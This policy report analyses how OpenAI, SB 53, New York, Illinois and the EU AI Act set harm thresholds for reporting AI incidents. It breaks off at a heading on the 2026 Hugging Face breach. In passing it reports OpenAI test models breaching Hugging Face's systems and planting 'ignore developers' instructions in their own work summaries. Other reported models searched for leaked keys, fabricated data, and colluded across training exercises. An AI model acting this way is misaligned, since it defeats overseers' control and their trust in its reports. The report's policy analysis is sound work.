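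Astra, an OpenAI model, was the first to reach a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. The rating describes what Astra can do and does not include a count of hacked systems or an estimate of losses.

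It still disrupted OpenAI's work. The evidence about Astra came within weeks of a breach in which OpenAI models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met the new security rules. A casualty threshold could not have prompted these steps, because there were no casualties.

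### The missing link between ability and harm

The case for testing ability is that if the first proof that a model can help make a biological weapon is an epidemic, it comes too late for any safeguard on that model. OpenAI similarly writes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Even complete incident data would be a poor guide, because a past record of zero attacks reveals little about a new model. Companies can also act on uncertain evidence, as OpenAI has done by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

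The weakness of this approach is that an ability has no fixed amount of harm attached to it. A simple calculation shows what is missing:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. On average, the model would add one successful attack a year. If a typical attack kills 10 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, far below OpenAI's threshold. If it kills 10,000, the toll is well above the threshold. The model's ability, and so its test result, could be the same in both cases. Capability tests provide evidence about how much a model raises the chance of success, but even "meaningful" help could mean an increase of a tenth of a percentage point or of ten.

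Companies seldom publish the other terms. OpenAI writes in its legal document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four kinds of risk, and that its cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates", but the published tiers contain only descriptions. Anthropic's August report also uses words for its main claims about misalignment, the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and catastrophic harm of several kinds as "likely to be mitigated".

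The standard for releasing a model is also vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't say what probability would be low enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considers the 2025 version clearly better than the first, but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and concludes that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

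Companies could answer that any published number would be mostly guesswork. Very few people have tried to make biological weapons, and nobody knows how many more would try with a capable assistant. This objection is strong against a single precise figure but weaker against a range. If a company published its lowest and highest estimates of attempts and deaths, outsiders could at least see which assumption made a release look acceptable. The framework's harm figure could then be used to judge releases, whereas for now it is mostly used to explain why the framework covers certain subjects.

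### How companies rate incidents internally

Companies also need to decide how urgent an actual incident is, but they publish much less about how they do this. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for events it learns about through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. They then check separately whether any law requires a report. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does. OpenAI has not published its severity scale, so outsiders cannot tell whether it measures severity by injuries, dollars, users or something else.

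One publicly known internal alarm is at OpenAI, where the monitoring system sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A probable violation triggers the alert regardless of how much damage it causes. This resembles Gomez and colleagues' proposal to escalate any loss of control immediately, except that the alert goes to the company's own staff.

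In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for disclosing model misalignment to the public, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment staff then assign to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay the details of any case.

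The tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, so a trivial event involving three outside companies could wait longer than a serious one that OpenAI already understood. That is a sensible way to set deadlines, but readers can't tell from the tracks which cases were worst.

The six cases would be hard to rank by harm in any event. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to ignore developers' messages to its summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Other models swapped answers between supposedly separate training exercises by posting messages in an internal software store. Measured in deaths or dollars, all of these would score at or near zero, and a count of affected summaries would apply only to the first.

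OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, and employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership. But the company still chooses what to publish. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until they agree on some, two companies could see the same behaviour in their models and only one could report it, without either breaking its own rules.

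## California's frontier AI law: fifty people or one billion dollars

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to a state agency. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers can be required to report an incident that injures only one person, or no one. The threshold people usually cite when summarizing the law, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, mainly defines the risks that developers must plan for.

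### Which harms require a report

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above that threshold in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
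- evade the control of its developer or user

The size of the harm is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If human hackers used a model to do $2 billion of damage, the attack would probably not count, because people directed it and the model stayed under its user's control.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

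A critical safety incident, by contrast, is an event that has already happened. The law lists four kinds, which require different amounts of harm. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Critical safety incident | Harm needed | Does property damage count? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
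| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, apparently above 50 people or $1 billion | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only as part of that risk |

The reporting threshold is much lower for injuries than for financial damage. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and tampers with factory equipment. The developer must report the incident if even one worker is hurt, however minor the injury. If the model injures nobody but destroys $900 million of equipment, the developer need not report it, unless the model also used the deception covered by the fourth kind of incident.

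The law's wording is ambiguous about the second kind. A risk normally materialises when the feared outcome occurs, which here means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. But a regulator could argue that a biological attack that killed ten people also qualifies if it might have killed thousands.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes "major property damage" among the results that make a loss of control reportable, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury. The law's whistleblower chapter has a separate list of critical safety incidents, which does include theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. An engineer could therefore be legally protected because they work on a kind of theft that the company has no duty to report.

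Of the four invented incidents at the start of this report, only the server intrusion could qualify, and only if the model deceived its developer in the process.

### Deadlines, recipient and secrecy

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency's form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the agency doesn't have to review those.

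The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The agency and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the agency must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Outsiders may therefore learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

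A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no civil penalty under this law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a serious weakness for the fourth kind of incident, because a model's deception of its own developer may leave no victim outside the company to complain.

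### From 100 people to 50

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather as much evidence as possible.

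The resulting draft had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to the July analysis by the state assembly's privacy committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September the number was 50. The dollar figure stayed the same, but much of the surrounding text changed:

| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
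| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting falls in share value |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
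| Loss of control | Reportable after death, bodily injury or financial damage | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis under the same title for a hearing on 11 September. It lists 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The list doesn't include the change from 100 people to 50, which widened the bill, and the analysis gives no reason for that change. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the cuts elsewhere, but that is a guess.

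The cuts probably matter more than the lower threshold for the number of people harmed. Few incidents injure between 51 and 100 people, but it is much easier to imagine a loss of control that costs money and injures nobody. The July draft would probably have required a report on the invented server intrusion, because it cost $50,000 to clean up.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and that the law's author now calls this omission a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law.

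### New York and Illinois use the same number

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although some of Illinois's provisions start a year later.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. The compromise, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of incident almost word for word.

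Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four similar kinds of incident. Wilson Sonsini identifies one real innovation, a yearly independent audit of large developers starting in 2028.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
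|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
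| Annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the date for Illinois's first summary. New York also exempts incident reports from its public disclosure law.

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted a threshold of 50 people, which is not explained in California's legislative analyses. The main practical difference between the states is how soon a company must report an incident. From January, a company that operates in all three will have to tell New York and Illinois up to 12 days before its California deadline.

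### How many dollars per casualty?

Dividing SB 53's $1 billion threshold by its 50-person threshold gives $20 million per casualty. The same calculation gives $10 million for the July draft and about $100 million for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, if that definition is read as 2,000 people and $200 billion.

One benchmark for these figures is the value of a statistical life, which regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million as its value for 2024. It raises the figure as prices and incomes rise, so a 2026 value would be somewhat higher.

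The last column of the table shows what the dollar threshold would be if it matched the number of people at $13.7 million each.

| Threshold | People | Dollars | Dollars per person | Matching dollar threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $685 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.37 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | $27 billion |
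| MIT scale, bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $13.7 million |
| MIT scale, top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million | $1.36 billion |

Each threshold can be met by either the number of people or the dollar amount, so the dollars per casualty are not a value that anyone has put on a life. California's legislators doubled that figure in the summer of 2025 by changing only the number of people, and nobody argued that a life had become worth twice as much. SB 53 and OpenAI also count serious injuries, which the Department of Transportation values at about a tenth of a death. At that rate, 51 serious injuries would come to roughly $70 million.

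The fifty-person and billion-dollar thresholds are alternatives, so harm counted under one does not count toward the other. An incident that killed 30 people and destroyed $600 million of property would meet neither. Valuing each death at $13.7 million and adding the property loss would bring the total to $1.01 billion, just over the dollar threshold.

Still, the hundredfold spread in the table shows that the balance between people and money differs greatly across these thresholds. Suppose one incident kills 10 people and another destroys $150 million of property. The deaths are closer to SB 53's threshold, because they reach 20% of it and the property loss reaches 15%. Under the July draft, the property loss would have been closer, at 15% compared with 10% for the deaths. On the MIT scale, the property loss is level 4 and the deaths are level 3.

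Measured against the value of a statistical life, the dollar threshold is relatively hard to reach under SB 53 and OpenAI's definition, and easy to reach on the MIT scale. The ratio of dollars to deaths also varies within the MIT scale. At the top of level 4, $10 billion is paired with a million deaths, or $10,000 per death. That supports Mylius's warning against comparing levels across categories.

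### What a dollar threshold leaves out

SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, "tangible or intangible", so it probably covers stolen data and stolen money as well as wrecked machines. Lost wages, medical bills and wasted time are harder to fit under that wording. If a cyberattack closed a region's ports for two weeks without damaging anything, businesses might lose $3 billion in sales, and a court would have to decide whether lost sales are lost property.

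The law expressly excludes a fall in share value. This is sensible, because a company's market value can drop by billions on a rumour and recover within a week.

Other harms have no market price. The sexualised images that Grok made of real people humiliated many of them, but humiliation is not property damage, and distress alone is probably not bodily injury. Economists can estimate a price for some of these harms by asking what people would pay to avoid them, and courts do something similar when they award damages. But someone has to make the estimate first, and a developer is unlikely to commission a survey in the 15 days it has to file a report.

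A dollar threshold also gives less weight to people who have less to lose. An attack that took $600,000 from each of 2,000 wealthy investors would total $1.2 billion and exceed the threshold. An attack that took $400 from each of 2 million poor households would total $800 million and fall short, though it might leave far more people unable to pay their rent.

One remedy is to weight losses by income. A common simplifying assumption is that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, if the claimants in the hypothetical benefits error had a fifth of the average income, their $12 million loss would count as $60 million. That is well above the $25 million voice-cloning fraud, if the firm's loss were left unweighted. The calculation is easy, but a regulator would need to know the victims' incomes and defend the weights.

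The value of a statistical life has a similar problem in principle, because rich people can pay more to avoid a risk. US agencies generally avoid this by using the same value for everyone, regardless of income, but a property threshold has no such correction.

### One fraud, 100,000 times

The words "a single incident" exclude large losses that build up across many small incidents. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, runs the same investment fraud on 100,000 people and takes $20,000 from each. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if each theft counts as a separate incident, each is far below the threshold, and the developer doesn't have to report any of them on the basis of financial loss. A $1.1 billion theft from a bank would count, although the bank could probably bear its loss better than most of the 100,000 people could bear theirs.

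The July draft would probably have covered the fraud, because it also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Prosecutors could still argue that the whole campaign is one incident, since SB 53 doesn't define "incident" and requires courts to interpret the law liberally. The AI Incident Database's editors counted the Taiwanese romance-scam ring, which had 20,000 victims, as one incident. The company's lawyers would reply that legislators removed the wording that covered schemes, and courts often treat such a deletion as deliberate.

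Restoring the July wording would fix this case but make it hard to decide when the reporting period should start. The total would pass $1 billion with the 50,001st victim, but nobody would notice at that moment because victims complain to banks and police forces in different places. The developer might see only a set of suspicious accounts. A workable rule would have to start the reporting period when the developer discovers the pattern and has reason to think the losses are large, which would again require some of the judgement that a fixed number is meant to remove.

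### The case for a high, countable bar

The July analysis defends the threshold as a way to capture "only the most dire situations". Legislators also had good reasons to want a clear number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce similarly wanted a "brightline threshold" in place of subjective terms in SB 53's whistleblower rules.

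However, a numerical threshold gives certainty only after someone has counted the harm. Estimating the damage from a cyberattack can take months, and the business groups warned that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 lets developers amend the details of a report later, but that doesn't help them decide whether to file one. The law also relies on terms that it doesn't define, such as "serious injury" and "meaningful human oversight".

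The need for certainty justifies a numerical threshold, but not one as high as fifty people or $1 billion. A low threshold can be just as certain if the harm is easy to count. NHTSA's crash reporting order applies when an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital, which is far lower than $1 billion in damage and at least as clear. SB 53 itself sets a low threshold for loss of control, where one bodily injury is enough.

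A high threshold saves staff time at the companies and the agency, and makes it less likely that trivial reports will bury an important one. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks and leaving room for experimentation. But few companies train models large enough for the law to apply, so even a much lower threshold might not produce many reports. That is hard to predict because nobody outside those companies knows how often their models cause smaller losses.

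If almost no event reaches the law's threshold, the reports will provide little evidence about whether the threshold is in the right place. That is hard to reconcile with another defence of the law, presented in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, that it is a first step that builds the evidence for future regulation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

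California could collect that evidence without giving up its focus on the worst cases. NHTSA asks for reports of serious crashes within five days and of lesser ones in a monthly batch. Large AI developers already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, usually every three months. Adding a short list of the times they lost control of a model, with or without injuries, would take little extra work and wouldn't interrupt anyone dealing with an emergency.

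## The EU AI Act: serious harms named without numbers

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of California's 50 people or $1 billion. Article 3(49) lists kinds of harm instead. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
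- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious. A breach of rights can also be enough, even when nobody gets hurt or loses money. Neither California's law nor the US crash-reporting order has this category. The Act requires that the harm has happened, so a near miss does not count as a serious incident.

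### Two reporting duties, only one of them in effect

The Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which develop or sell AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or for use as a safety component of certain products. They report to the regulator in the country where the incident occurred. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

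The duty for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. By November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

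Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents involving models, but Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), spells out what companies should report and when. A company that doesn't sign the code must still report by law "without undue delay", but has not committed to the code's deadlines.

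The duty for high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

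The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpone the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not formally change. But its duty to report incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that classify those systems take effect. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, accordingly lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules in its account of the delay.

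Many older systems will be exempt from the reporting duty even then. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 and whose design never changed significantly could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for as long as private employers used it.

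### How the Commission interprets "serious"

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the final version was expected to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it by early December. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) therefore remains the best evidence of how the Commission interprets the definition, though some of its examples are still placeholders. The examples in the last column of the table do not come from the Commission.

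| Term | The Commission's draft reading | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health | Life-threatening illness or injury, impaired body function, a hospital stay, or psychological illness that disrupts daily life | A few sleepless nights after an upsetting chatbot reply |
| Serious disruption of infrastructure | An imminent threat to life or safety, destruction of key infrastructure, or disruption of social and economic activity | A billing error at a water company |
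| Irreversible disruption | Damage that requires rebuilding, contaminates soil, water or air, destroys essential records, or disables a site that takes years to replace | A national blackout that ends the same day |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale | One applicant's unfair rejection for a loan |
| Serious harm to property | Property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price | €5 million of damage to a €200 million building that stays open |
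| Serious harm to the environment | Depends on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage | A small spill that clears within days |

Because an infrastructure disruption must be "irreversible" to count, a twelve-hour national blackout would not qualify if the power came back and nothing needed rebuilding, even though it might cost billions of euros. It would then be reportable only if it caused a death, an injury or property damage. A company that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report, which is sensible because engineers may need weeks to find out.

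The 5% test for property is relative, so small objects meet it more easily. Read literally, it would cover a €500 phone destroyed by an AI system but not the damaged building. The Commission also tells assessors to consider scale, monetary value, cultural importance and effects on people's livelihoods. These factors would presumably exclude the phone and might include the building.

The Commission reads "directly or indirectly" broadly. The harm must be one that would not have occurred in the same form without the AI, but a human decision can come in between. If software misreads a scan and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment, the software's error has indirectly caused any resulting harm. The provider must report harm from the system's intended use and from misuse that it could reasonably foresee, but not harm from unexpected mistakes by users. The OECD's definition of an AI incident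 has no such limit on misuse.

The Commission's draft departs furthest from the law's wording in its treatment of rights. Article 3(49) requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious but, unlike the OECD's definition, does not require a breach of rights to be serious. The Commission argues that the reporting duty is meant only for serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that need no action. It therefore limits the category to significant, large-scale interference with rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* also interprets the draft as covering serious violations that affect many people.

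The filter may be practical, but it leaves out the wrongful exclusion of one person, even though a single death is reportable. The draft also doesn't say how many people its added "large scale" threshold requires.

### A hiring system that rejects one ethnic group

Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software to 40 employers in four EU countries. Over a year, 2,000 qualified people from one ethnic minority apply for jobs through it. The software shortlists 400 of them, or 20%, compared with 40% of equally qualified applicants from the majority. At the majority's rate, it would have shortlisted 800.

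Nobody died, and the money lost is small. If one in ten shortlisted people gets a job, the group lost 40 jobs because of the 400 missing places. At €35,000 each, that is €1.4 million a year in wages, far below California's threshold. The loss to the whole economy may be close to zero, because the employers hired and paid other people instead. A measure of total dollars would therefore capture almost none of the injustice, which lies in who lost the jobs.

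Under the EU AI Act, the same case could be a serious incident once the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The draft guidance uses a hiring system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach of rights. It also uses that system to illustrate indirect causation, because the employer never sees the candidates the software screens out.

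The provider would need to know quite a lot before it could recognise the incident:

- **The applicants' ethnicity.** CVs often don't state it, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus lets providers process it to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- **The outcome of each application.** The employers hold most of this information.
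- **Who was qualified.** The provider needs a standard that does not depend on the software's own scores.
- **The cause of the gap.** It could come from the software, from an employer's settings or, in a small sample, from chance.
- **Whether the gap is unlawful.** EU equality law allows some neutral criteria that disadvantage a group if they are a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Fluency in a language might be one.
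- **The scale.** The provider must decide whether 400 people are enough, and count the countries involved.

The Commission acknowledges in its overview that it can be hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone in a hiring decision. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, and each of the 40 employers sees only its own share of the pattern. The provider is best placed to combine the data, but the 15-day limit starts only when the provider, or in some cases the employer, becomes aware of the incident, which gives companies a reason not to look for one. The Act partly counters this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to check for bias and monitor their products after sale, though those duties are also subject to the delay or depend on it.

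### Can a developer tell what is reportable?

DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the definition's terms as undefined or vague. The criticism is strongest for breaches of rights. A company can find out within days whether a patient went to hospital, but a court may take years to decide whether a hiring practice broke equality law. Companies also have reason to fear that a report will look like an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not one. That reassurance helps, but a company may still not know whether it has anything to report.

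Discrimination and loss of privacy have no natural price, so measuring harm only in deaths and dollars would exclude violations of rights. The usual reply extends this argument to all numbers, but it is weaker there because regulators can count the people affected, as EU rules for financial firms already do.

Even discrimination can be tested numerically. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. In the hiring example, the minority's rate is half the majority's. A rule could require a report whenever a gap of that size persisted over, say, 500 applications. The provider would still need the ethnicity data, but it would not have to judge whether it had broken the law. The regulator could decide later whether the gap had a lawful explanation.

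Such a test would not work for every right. Software that infers a customer's genetic risks from pharmacy purchases, one of the Commission's examples, breaches privacy without producing a selection rate. It therefore still makes sense to have a general category for rights, with countable triggers for the common cases. The draft already has such a trigger for health, counting a hospital stay as serious harm. The phrase "large scale" is narrower than the law's wording but still doesn't give companies a definite number.

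For one type of abuse, the EU has gone further and banned the product. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The ban doesn't require anyone to count victims, but it does have to define which images it covers. The law's recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so many of Grok's bikini images would probably fall outside the ban.

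### Reporting deadlines as a ranking of harms

The Act ranks its four categories only implicitly, through its deadlines. The table compares the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* with those in the code for general-purpose models. The code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
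|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement" across several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rights | 15 days | 15 days |

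Under Article 73, a wrecked substation that hurts nobody must be reported sooner than a death. The only reason the article gives is that the reporting period must take account of severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) likewise describes the code's deadlines as depending on severity. If severity were the whole explanation, the EU would be treating the loss of a substation as worse than the loss of a life.

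Urgency explains the order of the deadlines better. The Commission's first stated aim for Article 73 is an early warning system, and when software fails at one power company, others may be running the same software. Stolen model weights are also urgent because thieves can copy them within hours. It may also take longer to establish that an AI system contributed to a death. But this does not fully justify ten days, since a fault that killed one patient could kill another the next day. NHTSA gives companies five days to report a fatal crash. Article 73 narrows the gap by requiring a provider to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, with ten days as the outer limit.

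The deadline is ten days whether one person dies or 500 do, but it can be much shorter when several countries are affected. An infringement is widespread if, for example, the same operator harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The hiring software, used in four countries, might meet that definition, which would cut its deadline from 15 days to two. The draft adds that the event must also be a serious incident in its own right.

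The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). Companies that follow the code should report a serious theft of model weights even if it has injured nobody, whereas California requires a report only after a death or bodily injury. The code also explicitly extends harm to health to include mental health. A company reporting a serious incident should include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it, but the code does not require separate reports of near misses.

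Both sets of rules allow early reports to be incomplete. The code then calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company may put several similar incidents in one report, but doing so doesn't add their harm together to reach a threshold.

### Exemptions for regulated sectors

Some of the deaths and disruptions named in Article 3(49) will never be reported to an AI regulator under Article 73, because other EU laws already require reports of them. If AI in a medical device kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device rules. The AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

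The same limit applies to providers of AI for sensitive uses if another EU law imposes an equivalent duty on them. The draft guidance applies the limit to banks and to systems that help run electricity, water, gas, heating, traffic and digital infrastructure. In one of its examples, a provider would still report software that cuts power to poorer districts first during a shortage.

The draft guidance treats irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as the most urgent kind of incident, but it also says that providers of AI for critical infrastructure need only report breaches of rights. The two-day deadline for reporting disruptions would therefore rarely apply. A software supplier might still have to report a disruption if the other reporting laws bind only the utility that uses its product, because the exemption in Article 73 depends on the provider's own duties. The final guidance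 will need to clarify which providers must report disruptions.

Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships. The Omnibus also excluded machinery, to avoid overlap with the separate machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The draft guidance was written before this change and still lists machinery as covered. If an industrial robot's AI safety component failed and killed a worker, the case would now fall under machinery and workplace safety rules.

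The exemptions spare companies from reporting the same death twice, and specialists in medical devices are better placed than a general AI regulator to investigate a faulty scanner. But reports of deaths involving AI will be scattered among agencies with different definitions and forms, so nobody could get a European total from Article 73 reports alone. For the exempt medical, financial and infrastructure systems, Article 73 reports will cover only breaches of rights, the category that companies find hardest to recognise.

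## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: an incident below California's threshold

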